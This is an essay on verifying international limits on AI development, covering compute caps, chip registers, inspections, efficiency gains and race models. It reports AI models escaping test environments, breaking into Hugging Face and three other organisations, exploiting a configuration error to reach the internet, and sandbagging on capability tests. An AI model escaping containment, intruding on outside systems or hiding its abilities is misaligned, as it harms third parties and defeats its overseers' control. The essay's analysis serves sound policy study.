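In March 1946, before any of these treaties existed, the State Department published a more radical answer to dual use, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, led the committee responsible for it. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led the committee's advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Acheson–Lilienthal report concluded that a ban on atomic weapons would fail if countries kept their own nuclear industries and relied only on inspectors to police them.

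It argued that a national enrichment plant would be legal or illegal depending on where its product went, so inspectors would have to follow the material through every stage and judge the owner's intentions. Countries would also compete to build such plants in case the agreement collapsed. Good scientists would be reluctant to spend their careers checking other people's work, and less able inspectors would fall behind the technology.

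The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium supplies and own and run the dangerous plants. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. The authority's scientists would do research to stay expert enough to recognise a secret project.

The proposal would have made violations much easier to detect. If no country could legally own an enrichment plant, inspectors would only have had to find one to prove a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would also have spread its own plants among several countries. A government that seized those on its territory would have given the others an obvious warning, and would still have needed time to turn the material into weapons.

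The Acheson–Lilienthal Report solved the inspection problem by asking governments to give up control of an industry. The Baruch Plan, the American version presented to the United Nations, failed, and the IAEA later adopted the combination of national ownership and inspection that the report had called unsafe. The report's warning was partly right, since Iraq and North Korea both built secret programmes while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it underestimated how many countries would run their own reactors and choose not to build a bomb.

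### How far technology explains arms control

Vaynman and Volpe's evidence is thin for the technologies they expect to be easiest to limit. Only two episodes belong to that category, and one is the treaty on weapons in orbit that neither side wanted much. They also excluded electronic components, production methods and support equipment such as telegraphs, because governments had little reason to want limits on them. Excluding these technologies makes their test harder to pass, because most were widely used and hard to distinguish, and no treaty limits them.

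The results also depend on how the researchers classified each technology. They describe both chemical and biological weapons as specialised weapons whose related civilian technologies are used throughout the economy. Yet they put chemical technology among those with few uses, because its military role is small, and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. If they had put chemical technology in the dead zone too, the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a major exception to their theory.

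Aircraft raise a similar doubt. Vaynman and Volpe class military aircraft as easy to distinguish throughout their history. But Coe and Vaynman argue that states failed to limit air forces between the world wars because military aviation was hard to separate from civilian aviation, and they quote officials who said so at the time. The classification may be right for modern fighters but wrong for the bombers of the 1920s, which resembled airliners.

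Politics may also matter more than technology. Both governments must be open to a deal before negotiators can usefully discuss inspections, according to *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an analysis from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American group sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider essential to their goals. The Soviet Union did accept limits on ICBMs, which is evidence against the strongest version of that claim, but those limits left each side with more than enough missiles to destroy the other.

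Governments can also want the same treaty for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival as three aims of such negotiations. Maurer argues that the Nixon administration combined them when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Even an easily verified limit may therefore fail if one side thinks the limit would put it at a disadvantage.

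Vaynman's 2026 book also gives politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. That argument fits the INF Treaty, which followed a change of Soviet leader, at least as well as the account based on better inspections does.

The end of New START is the clearest sign that being able to count missiles makes a limit possible but does not make governments want to keep it. Russian and American missiles were as easy to count in 2023 as they had been in 2011, and inspectors had already shown that the procedures worked. Russia withdrew its cooperation because of the war in Ukraine and American support for Kyiv.

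## What a limit on AI capability would count

Missile treaties limited objects that had no civilian use and that each side could count. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to fail because there is no comparable object to limit. They think military AI systems will probably look just like civilian ones, so a rival would need access to their inner workings to tell them apart. They expect governments to refuse that access because AI will be part of so many weapons and products that even a little information about an algorithm could expose military weaknesses or trade secrets.

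They therefore suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. A government can often observe the effects of an attack without inspecting the software behind it. They concede that it can then respond only after the attack has done its damage.

### Limiting all large training

This forecast applies to agreements that single out military AI. Governments could instead limit every large training run, so inspectors would not need to know whether a model's future users were bankers or soldiers. The Acheson–Lilienthal report applied the same reasoning to enrichment plants in 1946. If no country may own one, finding one proves a violation.

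Large training runs also leave physical traces. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* recommends basing checks on compute because officials can detect, measure and withhold it more easily than data or algorithms. TSMC alone makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

A limit on all large training runs would remove the need to separate military from civilian AI. Inspections could still expose secrets, because inspectors would have to check data centres that may serve companies, armies and intelligence agencies at once. The limit would also restrain commercial products, which the missile treaties never did.

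### Five things officials could count

| What to limit | What officials would measure | Who could measure it | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number and speed | Chip makers, and inspectors at factories | What the owners run on them |
| Data centres | Location, size and power supply | Intelligence agencies and electricity suppliers | Small sites, and the work done inside large ones |
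| Training compute | Operations used in a run | The operator, with inspectors or monitoring devices to check | Better methods, and gains made after training |
| Tested capabilities | A model's scores on set tasks | Developers and government institutes | Abilities that nobody tests for |
| Research activity | What researchers are working on | National agencies and foreign interviewers | Ideas that leave no physical trace |

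Chips are the closest counterpart to missile launchers. Inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large high-speed memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A complete register of chips would put a ceiling on how much computing a country could do. It would have to include chips sold before the agreement and chips from China's own factories. It might also have to include gaming chips, the most powerful of which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

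Large data centres are easy to find. Scher and colleagues measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. They think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to locate.

A limit on training compute applies to the training run itself. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The operator knows how many operations a run used, but outsiders need access to records or measuring devices to find out.

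Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments care about, and Britain's AISI and America's CAISI already run them. But testers can only test a model that already exists, and by then someone may have copied its weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says scientists cannot yet reliably verify a model's inner workings, so evaluators mostly learn about the abilities they thought to test. A model may also perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

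Restricting research would address improvements that don't require more chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work, so governments could interview them and track where they work. But researchers could withhold information in interviews, and they may not need a large building to develop a new idea.

### A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations

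The most detailed proposal, a draft treaty published in November 2025, would limit chips, data centres, training compute and research. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

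| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training | Above 10²² FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Any training | Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Owning a set of linked or neighbouring AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

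The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The chip threshold makes the compute threshold harder to evade. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second at half their top speed. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The largest permitted unmonitored cluster would therefore be practical for small training runs but not for banned ones.

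The proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below current practice. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the ceiling, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would also have been illegal. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. Governments could not recall models whose weights were public, so the draft lets people keep running them and limits only how much further they can train them.

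Before a training run that needs approval, the developer would have to submit its code, its training data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to check that the code used only methods on an approved list, then approve the run in writing. The technical body could then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

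Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them to declared sites and register them. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. At the sites, inspectors, cameras and power meters would help show whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Linking the chips with slow cables could hinder training, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a model does.

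The monitoring has to be continuous because a large data centre could break the limit quickly. A site with 100,000 H100s running at half speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in about three hours and 10²⁶ in about twelve days. Under New START, 18 inspections a year were enough partly because a country would have needed months to load extra warheads onto a large share of its missiles.

Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but accepted that neither government was willing to. They assumed that the models of August 2025 could not do much of the research towards superintelligence themselves. That assumption is weaker now that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. If existing models can do such research, inspectors also have to monitor what those models do, which the MIRI researchers warn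 would be more invasive and might become impossible.

### Declared and monitored training runs

Two rivals that reject a ban might still want warning of each other's progress. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of compute before it began. Runs of that size would be illegal if they were undeclared or if monitors could not follow them, but the agreement would not cap the size of declared runs.

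AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large clusters would keep records that are hard to alter unnoticed. A jointly run secretariat would compare selected records with lists of chips and other evidence, and could request a visit if they did not match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Monitors would have to raise the alarm during a training run, because a warning has little value after the developer has finished and copied the model.

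Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, draws three warnings from the history of arms control. One, from Coe and Vaynman's work, is that information that shows compliance also exposes secrets. To check a run, monitors might need to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what work they are doing. This could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where it has shortages, which sites do national security work and how a company organises its training.

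Better monitoring can also make spying easier. Even bare totals, collected over months, could reveal how often a company runs experiments. A rival could combine them with satellite images and data on electricity use and hiring to estimate when the next model will appear. It could also store all this information and reanalyse it later with stronger AI. A government deciding what to disclose therefore has to guess what future systems could infer from it.

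Politicians, not engineers, decide how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a scientific measurement. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections. With AI, governments would have to decide how large an undeclared training run must be before monitors are expected to detect it, and how reliably and how soon they must do so. Opponents of a deal could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the deal can't be verified.

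Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying allows less access, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. The rival's domestic critics then demand more access, which increases the first government's fear. Stronger AI speeds up this cycle because it helps both the people who analyse the data and those who might cheat.

He proposes two ways to slow it. Monitoring systems should separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and let the inspected side check what information left the site. The two countries should also test disputed weaknesses together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades, which is too long for AI.

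The cycle is a plausible prediction, but no government has yet tried to monitor AI in this way. Negotiators can sometimes escape it by asking for less, as the United States did in the INF Treaty negotiations when it dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time. It is harder to solve the problem that the leading country may not want to give warning. Daley acknowledges that his bargain works only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent.

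### What monitors can check now

Harack and colleagues studied whether technology could be used to verify compliance without revealing secrets. In their report for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, they make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms may improve quickly and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work. The table gives their ratings from July 2025.

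| Agreement | Verifiable now? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

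These ratings support Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for finished weapons but not for data centres. Unlike a weapon, whose owner wants to hide how it works, a data centre stays in one place, and its operator can attach equipment that reports only selected facts.

Under one scheme, a data centre's equipment would produce a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data used in a calculation. The string would not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if someone changed them. The operator would later send the data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and secured. A program there that both had examined would confirm that the data matched the strings, check whether the calculation obeyed the rules, and report only the result.

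The strings could come from security features in the newest AI chips or from new devices on the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. They also say many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of using the network devices at scale.

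Experts disagree about how soon checks on AI limits could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some estimates put hardware-based checks two years and tens of millions of dollars away, while others consider them impossible. It also doubts that the security features in current chips could withstand every attack by a state. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposes six layers of checks but concludes that significant research progress is still needed. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, remains optimistic that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

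The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks it will be possible, immediately or soon, to check how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and inference. These checks would work better for an agreement to exchange information than for one that depends on catching a government determined to cheat.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja argue in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) that governments could start without any new technology. They propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work records, code and data on chip use, but they could not change anything in the companies' systems.

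The companies already collect much of this information. According to Choussat and Khoja, most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments, so they would only have to let inspectors read these records. The inspectors could use AI to search the records for possible violations, then investigate those themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another MIRI report, supports part of this argument, stating that physical access can often replace technical checks that are not yet feasible.

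Whole-lab inspection could enforce rules that a compute cap cannot. Inspectors could check whether AI systems were designing their successors, how long those systems worked unsupervised, and how much compute the company used to run models internally. They could also check whether further training was making a model better at medicine or at writing code, and allow one but not the other.

Whole-lab inspection also depends on counting chips, because inspectors inside known companies cannot rule out a secret project elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja would obtain production and sales records from the main chip makers and compare them with the chips that inspectors had seen. They would use satellite images and electricity data as a further check.

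The other major problem is that a rival's inspectors would learn trade secrets about how a company builds its best models. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets already leak through job changes, publications and espionage, so inspections would not change much.

This reply probably understates how much inspections would give away. A spy gets some documents and may not know which ones matter, while an inspector could read nearly everything and ask the staff to explain it. Chinese models still trailed American ones by months in late 2026, which suggests that secrets leak slowly or that having them is not enough to catch up. Inspectors could also learn about security flaws the company had not yet fixed. The leading country would reveal more than it learned, although its secrets would be worth less if the agreement did slow both sides.

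Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted each other's warheads. But the host country could cover its warheads to hide their design, and INF Treaty inspectors monitored a missile factory from outside. Negotiators made these inspections acceptable by limiting what inspectors could see, whereas whole-lab inspection depends on inspectors seeing almost everything.

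Researchers also disagree about how much inspectors could prove. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of confidence that an audit of an AI company could provide. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but they consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The audits they describe cover a wide range of safety claims, and it may be easier to show only that a company has not used thousands of chips for an unapproved run. Harack and colleagues think governments could fairly quickly set up checks that rely on people, but that these checks are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

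### How a compute cap erodes

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, so the limit allowed the same maximum explosion every year. A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models over time, because developers find ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations.

If training efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, a permitted run after t years can achieve what would have taken gᵗ times as much compute at the start. After three years, that multiple is 3³ = 27 with a threefold annual gain and 6³ = 216 with a sixfold gain.

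| Annual gain in efficiency | Worth of a permitted run after three years | Time until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches one of 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times as much | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 216 times as much | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 729 times as much | 2.1 years |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from a 2024 study. The sixfold figure is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability score, C. The researchers relate the score to training compute, F, by

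C = k ln F + b,

where k is how much extra compute raises the score and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because all the models in a family used the same methods but different amounts of compute. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Developers could therefore reach the same score each year with e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, less compute.

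This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three families give different values of k. The plausible range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year. With no gain, a cap would never weaken, while at fiftyfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today in about fourteen months. An analysis of the models with the best methods, rather than the highest scores, gave a central estimate of ninefold a year and a range of threefold to fortyfold.

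Progress also comes in jumps. According to the 2024 study, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer. A regulator who lowered the cap steadily each year could fall far behind after one such invention.

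The same research gives a reason to think erosion might slow under a cap. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but the gain may have been only about 20-fold for very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. If new methods help most when runs are large and growing, stopping that growth could also reduce their gains. Growth has not stopped yet, so the size of the effect is unknown.

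A cap on training compute would slow AI even if methods kept improving at the old rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year on its scale, and that better methods would have added about 0.3 points a year with compute held constant. Freezing training compute would therefore have removed a little under half of the progress. The MIRI draft also restricts research because a cap alone would not stop the progress that comes from better methods.

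### When a falling cap reaches ordinary businesses

Officials could offset the erosion by lowering the cap every year. To keep a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP equally strict after three years, they would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP if efficiency tripled each year, or to about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP if it rose sixfold each year.

Limits that low would affect companies with no interest in frontier AI. Suppose an insurer takes an open-weight model with 100 billion weights and trains it further on 10 billion tokens of its own documents. At six operations per weight per token, the job takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft's opening thresholds, the insurer would not have to report it. If officials cut every threshold to a third of its level each year, the job would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors after about six months and would be illegal after just over two and a half years.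 With yearly cuts to a sixth, it would be illegal after about nineteen months.

The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too. At the threefold rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to less than one after three years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to matter. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is another reason they want to restrict research. By contrast, lowering the limit on missiles never brought airliners or lorries under the treaty.

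### Gains from inference

A cap on training also does not cover what a developer does with a finished model. Letting the model reason for longer often improves its answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such methods as a way to improve capability after training. Daley considers training compute useful in the near term but not permanently, because a model can gain new abilities without a new training run.

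A model with one trillion weights uses about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. Solving a problem with 1,000 tokens of reasoning therefore takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and using a million tokens takes a thousand times more, about 2 × 10¹⁸. The model's training compute is the same in both cases. A developer can also have many copies work together, as Anthropic did when more than 1,000 instances of Fable 5.2 wrote an operating system.

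Governments could also limit inference, but civilian and military users may run the same weights, so monitors would have to examine the requests to tell them apart. A limit on all large training was meant to avoid the need to make that distinction.

A ceiling on the total number of chips would restrict both training and inference without anyone having to read users' requests. It would also limit how many customers a company could serve. A low enough ceiling would force every AI company to turn away subscribers, as Moonshot did in July 2026.

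## What restraint costs when the product earns money

A cap on chips would cost AI companies sales if it forced them to turn subscribers away. Many people therefore expect limits on AI to be harder to agree on than limits on missiles. They reason that a country saves money by giving up a missile, but giving up a better AI model means losing its revenue and any benefits to medicine, education or industry.

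In November 2026, President Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules on AI but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

### Who lost when a government gave up a weapon

Arms control saved the American treasury some money. President Nixon's 1969 plan for missile defence called for up to twelve sites. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States completed only one, and shut it down in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

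But military spending also provided income to companies and communities. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, but its main contractor, Rockwell, had spread the work among suppliers in 48 states, and President Reagan revived the aircraft in 1981. To win Senate votes for New START, which lowered the ceiling on deployed weapons, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads, and the maintenance budget grew. In 2014 the Air Force had to remove some missiles to meet the treaty's limits. Under pressure from senators whose states had missile bases, it kept 50 emptied silos in working order instead of closing them.

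Forgoing a missile therefore saves its cost, but a treaty may not reduce total spending. Even so, a government could compensate its contractors more easily than AI companies. It was the contractors' customer, so it could cancel one weapon and order another from the same firm, but it cannot make the public buy a different product from an AI company such as Anthropic.

### What a cap would leave on sale

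Developers could keep selling their existing models under a cap on new capability. If every developer stopped at the same level, none would lose customers to a rival's better model, and they could use the chips now used for training to serve customers instead. Sales might keep growing for years, since few workers use AI daily yet.

A cap that stopped the leading developers would make their profits less secure. Makers of open-weight models could still catch up with them, probably within a year, and customers could then get a similar model for little more than the cost of running it.

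Shareholders would lose the most because they have paid for growth that has not happened yet. Anthropic's share sale in November valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors would pay only five times revenue for a company whose product had stopped improving, Anthropic would be worth about $340 billion. It would have lost over $1.1 trillion of its market value because of the cap, even with all its products still on sale. It would still have to pay for much of the compute it has ordered in expectation of higher sales.

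The public would lose too, but it's harder to say how much. A temporary cap would delay new treatments rather than prevent them, although patients who die in the meantime would never receive them. Governments could reduce this loss by exempting some uses, as the MIRI draft treaty does for medicine. Giving up missiles would not cause this loss, because missiles have no medical use.

### How lost income changes the bargain

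In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, S is the value an agreement creates by avoiding a race or a war. Lost sales and lost public benefits reduce S, so each side has less to lose if the agreement collapses.

In the earlier example, S was 5 and the gain from successful cheating, G, was 20, so a rival could deter cheating with only an 11 percent chance of detecting an unfinished effort. If commercial losses reduce S to 2, the rival needs a 44 percent chance. At S = 1 it would have to detect every attempt, and if S falls below 1, no amount of monitoring would be enough.

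However, the commercial value of AI can also make cheating less rewarding. A company can't earn much from an illegally trained model without selling it, and customers and rivals would soon notice an unusually capable product. If this reduces G from 20 to 15 while S stays at 2, the required chance of detection falls from 44 to 17 percent. This helps most against a company that cheats for profit. A government could still use a secret model for spying or weapons research without selling it.

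### What accidents cost a seller

The case against limits also leaves out the financial return from restraint, even though a company that sells AI can lose a lot from an accident. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told prospective investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even another company's, could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

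Delaying a product can make financial sense even when it means losing sales. Suppose a new model would add $10 billion a year to a company's sales. A seven-week delay would cost the company about $1.3 billion of that. If the delay lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, it is worth the lost sales as long as the accident would cost the company more than about $135 billion. For a company worth $1.25 trillion, that is about 11 percent of its value.

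The makers of nuclear weapons had less reason to fear such losses. Since 1957 the American government has indemnified its nuclear contractors against claims from accidents, so the public bears most of the financial risk.

AI companies still have too little reason to be careful. A company can lose no more than it is worth, however much harm it does to other people. A careful company can also suffer from a rival's accident, so it may conclude that its own care makes little difference. The owners of American nuclear power stations faced this problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Within months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from across the industry to inspect each member's plants. The owners continued to sell electricity but gave up some independence.

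### A race in which second place pays

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The model leaves out sales, but a small change to it shows how they matter.

In the model, n teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a skill, x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it does, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. The number e measures enmity between the teams, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

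Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se on average. But the team wins one time in n, and its AI is then less likely to be safe, which costs it δ/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(ne),

and if this is more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

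Income for the loser reduces e. With two teams and μ = 1, e is 1 if the loser gets nothing, and each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, which makes disaster as likely as success. If the loser earns 0.4 from selling its own product, e falls to 0.6 and safety rises to about 0.83. If the loser earns 0.5, both teams take full precautions.

Runners-up in commercial markets still earn money. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars a quarter, whichever has the better model. But that income also attracts more competitors. With e = 0.5 and four teams, safety falls back to 0.5, the same level as with two teams that care only about winning.

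The three researchers also found that information can make a race more dangerous. If two teams know their own and each other's skill, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in skill, because any more caution would tempt its rival to take risks and overtake it. At e = 1 and μ = 1, safety then averages about 0.33, compared with 0.5 when they know neither. If the loser earns 0.5, the average rises to about 0.58, so income for second place improves safety in this case too.

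Anyone can test a released AI model, so the AI race is closer to the version with full information than a secret weapons programme is. The finding also suggests that if two closely matched countries agree to exchange information and learn exactly how close they are, each may cut precautions unless they also agree on safety rules.

Second-place income may not be enough to make teams choose full safety. The model assumes that a disaster leaves everyone with nothing, but a company may survive a smaller accident. If everyone still gets 0.3 after an accident, two teams with e = 0.5 choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of full safety. And if governments or companies expect the first superintelligence to take over every market, they will expect little or no income from second place, and e will rise back toward 1.

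### What the companies stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training and moved resources to safety. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, says that for two weeks the company stopped the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and started to release GPT-6 Astra six days after that run began.

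OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and internal use of them for 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October.

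At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October and had failed internal safety tests. It released another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Sol. On 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

Anthropic stopped less of its work. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it announced that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations with outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

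Both companies were therefore willing to delay work when they thought their own models were unsafe, even without a treaty. But these pauses lasted weeks, and customers could keep using the models already on sale. The pauses are weak evidence that companies would accept a long limit on capability, which would require them to hold back models that had passed their tests.

Anthropic has told investors that it would not accept such a limit alone. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a commitment to slow down only if the whole industry does. In his reading, the company plans to have its models do more and more of the work of building their successors, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

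### Sales and funding after the pauses

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its internal target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Some September reports had put the figure near $70 billion, but that was probably the company's year-end target. The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say* gives $50 billion as the level reached and $70 billion as the goal.

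The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed to the stall in OpenAI's revenue, because customers who wanted a better model in October had a reason to look elsewhere. But sales did not recover when GPT-6.2 came out. Forlini reports that several early testers disliked it and that Google's new Neon model was taking customers. Gupta writes in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that a billing error at first undercharged most subscribers for GPT-6.2. The evidence therefore doesn't show how much revenue the delay cost.

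Investors at first seemed untroubled by OpenAI's caution. Just after it shelved the model, the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to 新智元's *踩刹车，但OpenAI要再融2000亿* ("OpenAI brakes but wants another 200 billion", 2026). Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that by early November OpenAI had lowered its target and received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It attributes the lower target to market conditions and worries about infrastructure spending. Even the lower valuation was 47 percent above the one from March, before any of the pauses.

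OpenAI also postponed its first public share sale. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to "get our feet under us" first. According to 新智元, he also wanted to make important decisions without the outside pressure a listed company faces. This supports the view that commercial owners make restraint more expensive, although a company in a falling market has other reasons to wait.

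Anthropic's partial pauses did not deter investors when it went public. It sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed, and by 4 December they were trading 45 percent higher. The buyers had seen a prospectus that discusses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out that the company's value depends on the continued spread of a technology that its own developers think could cause worldwide harm.

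### What firms and governments have agreed

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signatories. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development in case it becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

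Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can tell outsiders more about a company's models, but neither company accepted a limit on what it may build.

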